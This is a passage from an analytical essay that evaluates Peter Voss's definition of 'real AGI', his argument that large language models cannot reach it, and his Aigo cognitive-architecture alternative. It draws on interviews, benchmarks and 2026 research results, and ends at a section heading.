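# Peter Voss on "real AGI" and the limits of large language models

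## Who Peter Voss is and what he means by "real AGI"

Peter Voss is an engineer and entrepreneur who runs Aigo.ai, which sells conversational software to businesses. The company is also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general cognitive ability of a competent human. Voss argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot become AGI. He thinks the way to build AGI is with a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies the memory, learning, reasoning and control a mind needs and how they work together. His definition of "real AGI" is stricter than several rival definitions, mainly because it requires the system to learn while it is in use.

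Voss makes this case on Substack and Medium, in podcast interviews, and in two 2023 preprints with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade. He also has a commercial stake in it. *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, an undated Substack essay, describes the faults he sees in LLMs and then recommends Aigo's system as "the direct path to AGI". His commercial stake doesn't weaken his arguments about neural networks, but claims about Aigo's performance need evidence from outside the company.

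### Career

Voss, who is German by birth, moved to South Africa at 12 and worked his way up from production electrician to electronics engineer. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Peter Voss*, he started his first company, which built microprocessor-controlled systems for industry, in 1979. Three years later he started another, which sold computer systems to medium-sized businesses. Its main success was an enterprise resource planning package, software that firms use to run their accounting, purchasing and projects. The company grew to 400 people and went public in 1987, and Voss sold it in 1992.

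He told Earley Information Science, a consultancy with its own podcast, that he had come to see software as "inherently quite dumb" because a program would crash or do something senseless in any situation its programmer had not foreseen. He spent five years studying the theory of knowledge, child development, animal cognition and IQ tests. Two ideas from that period recur throughout his later writing. One is that human intelligence depends on forming abstract concepts. The other is the importance of metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. In a March 2024 interview with InTechnology, an Intel podcast, he traced the second idea to his work on a cognitive test in South Africa, which convinced him that metacognition predicts general intelligence better than any other single trait.

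In 2001 Voss started Adaptive AI Inc. to turn these ideas into prototypes. SmartAction followed in 2008 or 2009 (accounts differ) to sell the technology for automating phone calls to companies. He ran it until 2013, then set up a separate research firm, AGI Innovations, and in 2017 founded Aigo. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an interview from his time at Adaptive AI, he explained why he separated research from sales. He said that hard-coding human knowledge into a product is always the quicker and cheaper way to get good results, so paying customers pull an AI company towards narrow products. He therefore planned for the phone business to fund the research. He suggested that marketable, near-human AGI might be 18 months or three years away, but didn't settle on either. Aigo now does both research and sales, with one division for AGI and another for what Voss calls a "chatbot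 with a brain", which 1-800-Flowers uses in place of call-center staff.

### Where the term came from

Hosts usually introduce Voss as having helped coin the term "AGI", as MPCR Lab did in *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss* (2025). *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives his account of the term's origin. By 2001, several researchers wanted to return to the original aim of AI, machines that think and learn as people do, and they agreed to write a book together. In 2002, three of them, Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, coined "artificial general intelligence" for the title. Goertzel edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, and Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

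Goertzel's earlier accounts don't mention Voss. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalled that the provisional title was "Real AI", that he thought it too controversial and emailed friends for something better, and that Legg came up with the phrase. He told the same story in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was less sure in a later conversation with Lex Fridman, the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. There he thought that either Legg or Voss had suggested the term in a private email discussion, and guessed that both might believe they had invented it. He said part of their reasoning came from psychology, where "general intelligence", or the g factor, is what IQ tests try to measure. Voss explains the word "general" in the same way. Goertzel's uncertain memory of that email discussion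 is the best support for Voss's claim from anyone but Voss.

Mark Gubrud (1997) used the full phrase before any of them, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology could upset the military balance. The phrase appears in the abstract he submitted to a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and the paper defines it as AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and to do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. They would not have to be conscious. Goertzel, who learned of the paper only after his own book was out, describes Gubrud's use of the phrase as "in passing", which understates it.

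Gubrud coined the term if coining means using it first. If it means giving a research field its name, the credit goes to the group around the book. Legg is the most likely author of the phrase, and Goertzel spread it. Voss wrote a chapter and took part in the discussion over the title, so it is fair to say he "helped coin" the term, but not that he "coined" it.

### The definition

Voss writes that his present definition of AGI fits what the group had in mind in 2002. In the Substack essay, he defines AGI as a computer system that learns "incrementally, in real time, by itself" and can in this way come to do reliably any cognitive task that a competent person can, including discovering new knowledge and solving novel problems. Goertzel and Pennachin defined it quite differently, in wording quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, as a program that solves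 complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Their definition does not require real-time learning, so the history of the name does not support Voss's definition.

It has six parts, and each suggests a test.

| Part of the definition | What a system would have to show |
|---|---|
| Incremental learning | It adds one fact or skill at a time to what it knows, and keeps the rest |
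| Real time | It can use the new knowledge at once and later on, with no separate round of training |
| By itself | It finds and studies the material without a person preparing each step |
| Reliability | It gets the task right about as consistently as a competent worker |
| Any cognitive task | It can take up any desk job, including jobs its makers never planned for |
| New knowledge | It solves problems whose answers nobody has yet written down |

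Real-time learning is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can tell the system something new, correct it an hour later, and ask about it the following week. Voss gives no pass mark for reliability, although he treats 95% accuracy per step as too low for work that takes many steps. "By itself" seems to allow some outside help, since elsewhere in the essay he asks for a system that works "(largely)" autonomously, and he told InTechnology that a learner should ask a teacher when it does not understand. The sensible reading of "any cognitive task" is that the system could learn any job of this kind to the level of someone competent in it. A literal reading would demand more than any person can do, since no one can do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a translator. Voss himself speaks of a system teaching itself a profession by "hitting the books". He does not require physical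 skill. His "Helen Hawking" model, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, is an intelligence that thinks as well as a person but has narrow senses and little dexterity.

Globaia also quotes another definition from Voss, in which AGI matches or exceeds the real-time cognitive abilities of a "smart, well-educated human". Learning is arguably one of those abilities, but the definition does not explicitly require it. A system with fixed knowledge that answered an examiner as well as a good graduate could reasonably be said to meet this definition. It would fail the Substack definition, however good its answers, unless it could also learn an unfamiliar job and retain what it learned.

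The "well-educated" standard resembles the one in *A Definition of AGI*, a framework that compares AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten cognitive abilities at 10% each, and gave GPT-4 27% and the 2025 model GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage as a particular weakness. Because the scores are added together, a model that stored nothing could still reach 90%. Voss requires a system to meet every part of his definition, so one with no lasting learning does not qualify. OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which concerns results regardless of how the system acquired its skill.

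These differences matter in a current public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that it had, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's own definition would require assessing how much paid work the model can do better than people, while Voss's would also require checking whether it learns from that work and retains what it learns.

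### Whose intelligence is it?

Voss's insistence on learning rests on a distinction between external and internal intelligence. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers worked out which algorithms would produce strong chess, and the machine carried them out. It could not have taught itself checkers. In Voss's terms, its intelligence was external because it belonged to the programmers. A system has internal intelligence when it can work out for itself how to do something new. Voss and Jovanović describe the contrast as one between having knowledge and acquiring it.

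This is convincing for Deep Blue, but in the Earley interview Voss extends it to neural networks that predict how proteins fold, arguing that people solved the problem because they prepared the data and designed the network. By that reasoning, people would get the credit for whatever any artificial system solves, including Aigo, because every such system has designers. Voss and Jovanović (2023) say in *Concepts is All You Need* that their approach needs "a carefully designed curriculum". DeepMind's engineers chose AlphaZero's learning method, but they did not supply its chess strategy, which it learned by playing against itself. The distinction works better as a matter of degree, measured by how much of a new task the system can work out before a person has to step in.

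Voss relates this distinction to the history of AI using a scheme from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which divided the field into three waves. In the first, which dominated until about 2010, people wrote the rules and knowledge by hand. Examples include Deep Blue and the expert systems that companies once used for tasks such as diagnosis. The second wave arrived around 2012, when neural networks using very large amounts of data and computing power began to beat older methods at recognizing speech and images. AlphaZero and ChatGPT are second-wave systems. Third-wave systems would adapt to new contexts on their own, reason at a high level, learn from a few examples and explain themselves.

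DARPA's scheme is useful for classifying AI systems, but it offers no evidence about which technology will deliver the third wave. Voss and Jovanović's claim that cognitive architectures are "an obvious candidate" is their own interpretation. In the interviews, Voss equates the third wave with "Cognitive AI", his name for AI built on a cognitive architecture. But a second-wave system that gained third-wave abilities would fit DARPA's list just as well. Voss rejects the shortcut of attaching rules to a neural network. He wants designers to begin with what intelligence requires and to integrate the parts from the start.

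### How a large language model learns and runs

An LLM is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network is in effect one very long calculation, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, often many billions. Given a sequence of tokens, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next.

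Before training, the weights are more or less random. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove". Given everything up to the last word, the network assigns some probability p to "stove". The error, which engineers call the loss L, is −ln p. It comes to 1.61 if p is 0.2 and falls to 0.69 if p is 0.5. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how much L would change with a slight change in each weight w, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

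w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program averages the loss over large batches of text and repeats the step until it has worked through trillions of tokens. Any rules of grammar or facts about kettles that the network picks up are spread across the weights, and nobody enters them by hand. Developers then train the network further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding success on tasks, which also changes the weights.

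After that the weights normally stay fixed. When someone asks a question, the network calculates probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Voss calls such a model "read-only", which is accurate for the weights. Developers can later train the model on new material, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

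The text in front of the model does change from one moment to the next. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output. When Voss and Jovanović tested two models in August 2023, they listed a window of 8,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude 2. Later models accept far more. If a user mentions her office's new address, the model can use it as long as it stays in the window, but a new conversation starts without it.

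Software can work around this by saving a note outside the model and putting it back into the window next time. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) similarly searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. Continual learning, in the strict sense, means lasting learning from new experience during use, without a separate round of training. Neither method does this, and Voss doesn't count either as real-time learning because the core model doesn't change.

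## His case that large language models cannot become AGI

Voss makes this case most fully in his undated Substack essay, which is probably from 2024, two years before most of the evidence that now bears on it. He gives a cost for training GPT-4, so he wrote the essay after that model came out in March 2023. He doesn't mention models trained to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. He was making the same case that November in *Breaking the AI Mold* (2024), an episode of the podcast A Beginner's Guide to AI.

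### G, P and T

Voss starts from the requirements in his definition, above all real-time learning, and finds an obstacle to them in each letter of "GPT".

G stands for "generative". The model makes up its responses from training data of mixed quality, and Voss blames this for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). P stands for "pretrained". Developers can update the model only through long batch training, and he puts the cost of this at over $100 million for GPT-4. T stands for "transformer", the network design behind these models, which he says relies on "a form of backpropagation which inherently requires batch training". He concludes that LLMs are unreliable, expensive and unable to adapt, and that they always need a person to check their answers, write their prompts and keep them up to date.

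He considers several remedies but concludes, "No, it does not seem to be fixable." Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can reduce hallucinations, and so can a second LLM that checks the first. Voss thinks the gains are limited because the model can't tell good data from bad or detect gaps in its knowledge. Fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting. Long context windows are slow and costly, and the model can't reliably find or use what is in them because nothing has organized it. Document retrieval suffers from statistical errors in the index. He also asks how much of the work the LLM would still be doing once engineers had added all these measures.

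That doesn't follow from the list, which describes remedies that fell short when Voss wrote. To show that every remedy must fall short, he needs a reason why the obstacle is permanent, and his only one is the claim about backpropagation.

Voss (2024) lists seven mistakes in *The 7 Deadly Sins of AGI Design*, which OpenLink Software has summarized. Four of them (valuing knowledge over learning, building narrow AI, relying on the programmers' intelligence, and pretraining) repeat points he makes elsewhere. The other three are training on huge quantities of data, building concepts from statistics about words instead of features of real things, and having no theory of intelligence. According to the summary, a brain uses about 20 watts and a few million words, while AI models use gigawatts and tens of trillions of words. The word count leaves out everything a child sees and touches, but the gap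 is real. It shows that training is wasteful, but doesn't establish what a trained model can do.

### Can a network learn from one example?

Voss is wrong about T, because backpropagation does not need batches. The same update rule works when the loss comes from a single example. Developers prefer batches for practical reasons. A single example gives a noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, and averaging over B independent examples cuts the variance of that noise by a factor of B. Chips also process many examples at once more efficiently than one after another.

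The harder obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which he mentions only in passing. A toy network with two weights can illustrate it. The network answers question A by adding both weights, and the right answer is 1. It answers question B with the first weight alone, and the right answer is 0. If both weights start at 0.5, it gets A right but answers 0.5 to B. Suppose it then trains on B alone, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1. After one example, the first weight drops to 0, which corrects the answer to B but lowers the answer to A to 0.5. The network lost the right answer to A because it trained only on B, not because it lacked capacity. Weights of 0 and 1 would answer both questions correctly, and one more update on A followed by one on B would reach them exactly.

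The same thing happens among billions of weights. A small update on example i changes the loss on an older example j by roughly

ΔL_j ≈ −η × (∂L_i/∂w · ∂L_j/∂w)

where L_i is the loss on the new example, L_j is the loss on the old one, and the dot means multiplying the two derivatives for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the new example also helps with the old one. If it is negative, the old one suffers. Ordinary training keeps mixing old and new material, so the losses get repaired along the way. A model that learned only from today's conversations would have no such protection. Engineers can replay old examples, penalize changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or put new material in a small separate set of weights, but each method costs computing time or limits how much the model can learn.

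Voss's objection about pretraining is therefore his most serious one, and researchers outside his camp describe the problem in much the same way. Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, observes that a conventional model cannot learn from the facts and corrections its users supply. He proposes a second, compact network that turns this information into an adjustment to the main network's weights and revises the adjustment during the session. The adjustment is "low-rank", meaning that two thin tables of numbers replace one large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adjustment takes about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The paper includes a plan for comparing the method with prompts and retrieval, but the method is still a design for learning within a session.

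Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers, and let it run itself. The model identified the weights causing its errors and edited them without backpropagation. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. In another experiment it repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7% to 70%. The work took hours on a single graphics processor, so Voss is wrong that only lengthy and expensive batch training can update such a model. The results also weaken his claim that LLMs can't examine their own processes. This is still some way from real-time learning, because the model improved by working on graded problems in dedicated sessions, whereas a user who corrects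 a chatbot wants the correction to take effect immediately and last, without changing anything else.

### The 95% calculation

Voss makes a separate argument about jobs with many steps, such as customer support, where software has to question the customer, apply the company's rules and update its records. He writes that with 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through eight steps is only 66%, which is correct (0.95^8 = 0.663). At that accuracy, a 100-step job would succeed 0.6% of the time. To complete it half the time, a system would need about 99.3% accuracy per step (0.5^(1/100)).

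This assumes that errors are independent. If the software instead failed at every step for the same 5% of customers, it would serve the other 95% correctly from start to finish. If no customer were affected by more than one error, the success rate would be 60%. An average of 95% per step is compatible with any overall success rate from 60% to 95%.

Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggest that errors do cluster. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were independent, nearly all of the tasks would have had mixed results. Fithian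 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. If every extra step carried the same risk of error, the longer tasks would be clearly harder.

Voss also assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. An agent that writes code can run it, see the error message and try again. If it catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 1%, and it completes eight steps successfully 92% of the time. To complete 100 steps successfully half the time, it would have to repair about 86% of them.

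Actual performance has improved greatly. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If each quarter-hour of human work counts as one step, then under Voss's assumptions accuracy per step has risen from 84% to 99.4%. The comparison is rough because the newer tasks differ from the old ones, and the quarter-hour is an arbitrary unit.

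Voss can fairly reply that 50% is worse than the 66% he calls unacceptable. On his assumptions, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The 80% figures are particularly uncertain. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could double them for recent models. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So the 66% figure is a poor prediction, but Voss's worry about reliability on long jobs is still justified.

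### The definition against the evidence of 2026

AI systems have met Voss's requirement of discovering new knowledge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, Anthropic had published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed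 must grow exponentially with n, which the algorithm disproved.

These results also contradict Voss's claim that a person must always validate what an LLM produces. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But mathematics is unusual in having such a checker, and both problems were famous and had exact conditions for success. Models do much worse at tasks that require judging what is worth doing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. An LLM can therefore solve some hard problems "by itself", but much ordinary research still needs a person's judgment.

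For unfamiliar tasks, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which players have to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. Earlier in 2026 the best models could barely play, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports far higher scores for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,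 so lost memory explained part of what had looked like an inability to learn.

With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This bears directly on Voss's complaints about data and concepts. According to a summary of the interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he thinks AGI must learn from limited data and form abstract concepts on its own, and that LLMs can do neither. Astra learned each game from little experience and invented a compact notation for its objects and rules. But it did so after an enormous amount of training, and the harness kept its notes only for the duration of each game. The scores don't show whether Astra would play any better a week later. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

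"Any cognitive task" is a much broader requirement. AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found that Astra had never been given several of them. Its existing scores are uneven, with 97.6% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. The 3-SAT algorithm and the ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from different companies' models, whereas Voss asks for one system that can do it all. Ordinary office work tests that better than famous problems do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,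 tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Reliability remains a weakness of LLMs even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Voss himself says that AGI can have narrow senses. But a competent clerk who gets a simple question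 right will usually get it right again, so Voss is right to count this inconsistency against LLMs.

### Is it still an LLM?

Voss's best reply to the successes is that they come from systems unlike the "purely big data statistical models alone" that he criticized. Today's systems add software tools, some form of memory, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pre-training. On this view, the successes show that Voss was right, because developers had to go beyond the LLM to achieve them.

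Reinforcement learning does little to help his argument. It adjusts the same weights, usually by backpropagation. The resulting model still starts from pretraining and generates text token by token, and its weights stay fixed during use. If his objections based on the G, P and T in GPT were fatal, they would be fatal to this model too, so he can't exempt it without giving up that argument.

Voss's case is stronger for tools and memory. Mathematicians could hardly have trusted a 17-million-line proof without Lean, and better memory accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores. But Lean checks proofs but doesn't generate them, and Astra reached 62.7% using only its own notes. The LLM still does most of the work, which answers Voss's question about the added measures.

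The reply therefore supports only the modest claim that predicting text is not enough for AGI. It means abandoning the claim in his title, because if developers reach AGI by adding to an LLM, then LLMs were on the path to it.

Voss's case is still strong on lasting learning, though how strong depends on where the knowledge has to be stored. He wants the core model to change, but his definition says only that the system must learn. An assistant that wrote down a firm's accounting rules and applied them correctly the following week would have learned them in any sense an employer cares about. But notes take up space in the context window, the model has to find the right one, and a skill is harder to write down than a rule. Notes may be enough for one game, or for a task that would take a person a day or two, but nobody has yet shown that they are enough for a profession. Testing this would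 mean giving a system an unfamiliar job for several months and comparing its mistakes with those of a human trainee.

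## Aigo, the system he proposes instead

Voss designed Aigo to retain what it learns, which LLMs can't do because their weights are fixed. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović describe a system that would keep everything it knows in one knowledge graph, a store of items joined by labelled relations, and would update the graph as it learns. But the results they published in 2023 came from a system that lacked much of this design.

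### From features to concepts

The design starts with separate software that turns a sight or sound into a vector, a list of numbers that each measure some feature of the thing itself. The features might be the distances between parts of a face, or the height, frequency and speed of a ball's bounces. The system stores the dog Rover as one such vector, forms the concept "dog" from Rover and others like him, and then forms the broader category "animal" above it. Because each number has a label, the system can identify how two things are alike.

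LLMs use vectors too, but Voss and Jovanović object that an LLM's vectors reflect patterns in text instead of features of real things, all have the same length, and don't change after training. Voss gave InTechnology the example of word2vec, an older method, which he said puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because texts often mention dogs and cats together. This is a weak argument against LLMs because word2vec gives each word a single permanent vector, whereas an LLM uses its fixed weights to compute a new one from the surrounding text each time the word appears.

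The design is vaguest about abstract ideas. A camera can measure a dog's size and shape, but it isn't clear which features would define honor or marriage, two of Voss's examples of high-level abstractions. He says people build abstractions on top of other abstractions, but the paper gives no procedure for doing this, and its list of work still to do includes concept formation.

The same graph would serve as both long-term and short-term memory, and the system would activate the items relevant at the moment. Voss and Jovanović reject the usual practice of building memory, learning and reasoning as separate modules, because each function constantly depends on information from the others. They also want signals such as surprise, confusion and boredom to influence how the system thinks.

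Two statements from Aigo's own test show how a graph can handle a correction: Tina wants a dog and a cat, and then she actually only wants a cat. Aigo began the test with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "animal". After the first statement, the software would add Tina as a person, with separate "wants" relations to a dog and a cat. For the second, it has to find the same Tina, work out that "only" excludes the dog, and cancel that relation. Anyone who asks after that gets the corrected answer. Voss told the Data Engineering Podcast in early 2024 that the system can also tag each piece of information with its source and date.

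An LLM would have the same sentences only in its context window or in saved notes, and would have to work out the answer again each time someone asked. The graph is better suited to facts like these if the software understands the sentence, but working out what "only" means is much harder than storing relations.

### The test of August 2023

At the end of August 2023, Aigo compared its system with Claude 2 and GPT-4. The testers gave each system 419 simple statements and then asked 737 questions about them. They counted an answer as correct if it was on topic, grammatical and based on the right information. Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%.

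The company ran and scored this test itself, and the task suited a product built to remember facts from conversations. GPT-4's score is the least informative because the test was too long for its 8,000-token window. At about ten tokens each, the statements would take up roughly 4,000 tokens, and the questions and answers would probably add more than 10,000. If the test was run in a single conversation, the facts would have dropped out of the window long before the end. Claude 2's much larger window should have held the whole test easily, so lack of space doesn't explain its low score. That score supports Voss's complaint that models of the time couldn't reliably use what was in a long context.

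Neither 88.89% nor 35.33% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so the scorers presumably gave partial credit or left out some questions. Aigo's 88.89% also falls short of Voss's own standard. He considers 95% accuracy per step too low for customer support, and by the same calculation a system with Aigo's score would get through eight steps without an error only 39% of the time.

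More seriously, the tested system was not the one the paper proposes. Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that it no longer had integrated vectors or any sense other than language, and still relied on rule systems and hard-coded functions. Voss would call such rules external intelligence, the fault he finds in Deep Blue. The test therefore suggests that a partly hand-built program with a graph could track simple facts better than Claude 2, but it provides no evidence that the program could form concepts from features.

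Current models accept far longer inputs, which removes GPT-4's main obstacle, but they may still fail to use a fact correctly even when it fits. Repeating the test with a 2026 model would be cheap. In a fair version, someone outside Aigo would write new statements and score the answers without knowing which system gave them. The test should also let the LLM keep notes, as people now do when they use these models.

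### A thousand times faster

Voss says Aigo's graph is a thousand times faster than any commercially available graph database. The 2023 paper compares it with only one of these, Neo4j. Aigo took 0.446 seconds to find an item a million times, while Neo4j took about twelve and a half minutes, or roughly 1,670 times as long.

Much of the gap probably comes from overhead. Aigo's graph is in the memory of the program that uses it, whereas Neo4j normally runs as a separate program that receives and answers each request. Almost any program with a lookup table in its own memory would have a similar advantage. The comparison also timed only finding an item, but the main purpose of a graph database is to follow links between items. Neo4j's *Scaling Karpathy’s LLM wiki* explains that its database follows a direct pointer for each link, so the work a query requires depends on how much of the graph it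 visits, not on the graph's total size.

Speed matters to Voss's design because the system would consult the graph whenever it perceives or reasons. But fast access doesn't make the graph's contents correct, and the speed comparison doesn't measure whether the system can learn or reason.

### INSA

Aigo calls its current design INSA, for Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture. In *The Secret is Out*, an undated essay probably written around the start of 2026, Voss says his team took the commercial engine, removed all the hand-written rules and put vision back in. "Neuro" refers to fuzzy pattern matching and "symbolic" to reasoning with language and logic. Both use the same graph, and a metacognitive function is supposed to monitor and control the learning.

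This is an unusual kind of neuro-symbolic AI, which normally combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. INSA doesn't use backpropagation. Voss lists its main mechanisms as pattern learning, prediction, association, generalization, imitation and some reinforcement. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the field as a "broad church" and argue against the view that scaling up neural networks is enough. Their argument, if correct, supports many designs besides Voss's.

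About half of Aigo's 12 staff are what Voss calls "AI psychologists". They write the system's lessons, which roughly follow a child's development from the age of three, and tests of what it has learned. He says the system has reached the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old, with less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud computing. The essay gives no test scores. The comparison is also loose, because children make great progress at about four in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, and Voss lists this among the abilities still to be improved.

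In *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss said the team checks each new version against more than 20,000 lines of regression tests. The tests check whether the system still answers old questions acceptably, but not how well it handles unfamiliar ones. He also said the team constantly retrains the system from scratch, which takes anywhere from minutes to an hour or two. That is fast, and retraining makes sense while the engineers are still changing the algorithms. But constantly starting again gives the team little chance to show that the system can accumulate knowledge for months, which is the main thing Voss says LLMs can't do.

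### The roadmap and the forecasts

The 2023 paper sets out three stages toward AGI. To reach "High School" level, Aigo would need its vectors restored, along with concept formation, advanced language, the ability to learn actions, and some ability to gather and check knowledge by itself. "Graduate" level would also require better vision and control of a mouse, a better grasp of space and time, stronger metacognition and much more general knowledge. Further gains in autonomy, reasoning and capacity would bring full AGI. Voss and Jovanović expect LLMs to help supply the knowledge, although Voss considers LLMs a dead end for AGI.

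By the time of *The Secret is Out*, the team was working on the abilities of a five-year-old, still far short of "High School". FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), which announced Voss's February 20 talk in Austin, describes the engine as "now being upgraded to full human-level general intelligence".

Voss (2006) was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and said his own company projected three to six. Both periods had ended by 2016. The notes to a 2014 interview, which IEET also carried, mention his "[revised] optimism and timeline". In 2024, on The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, he said AGI "could be less than five years" away, whether it came from Aigo or another company. *The Secret is Out* gives a timeline of 18 to 24 months if Aigo can add about 50 people. In the 2026 interview, he said that with more funding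 the system could reach college-graduate level in about 18 months.

Armstrong and Sotala, who studied predictions about AI, classify forecasts like the last two as "plans", meaning predictions that a particular project will succeed if carried out. If the money never comes, the deadline can pass without proving the forecast wrong. Voss himself told the Data Engineering Podcast that he measures the time to AGI in dollars instead of years. But a lack of money doesn't excuse the 2006 projection, because it was for his own company, whose finances he presumably knew. He also wrote then that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. Some 20 years later he still sees no "fundamental theoretical or technical issues", but his record is a good reason to doubt him.

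The current plan is to take the system from a five-year-old's level to a college graduate's in 18 months, which means gaining roughly a year of human development every month. Voss expects progress to speed up once the system reaches the level of a child of about eight to ten, because it should then be able to learn largely by itself. This part of the plan would be easy to check. If the system reached that level and still needed people to write most of its lessons, the plan would be in serious trouble, however much money Aigo had.

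### Money and the "Narrow AI Trap"

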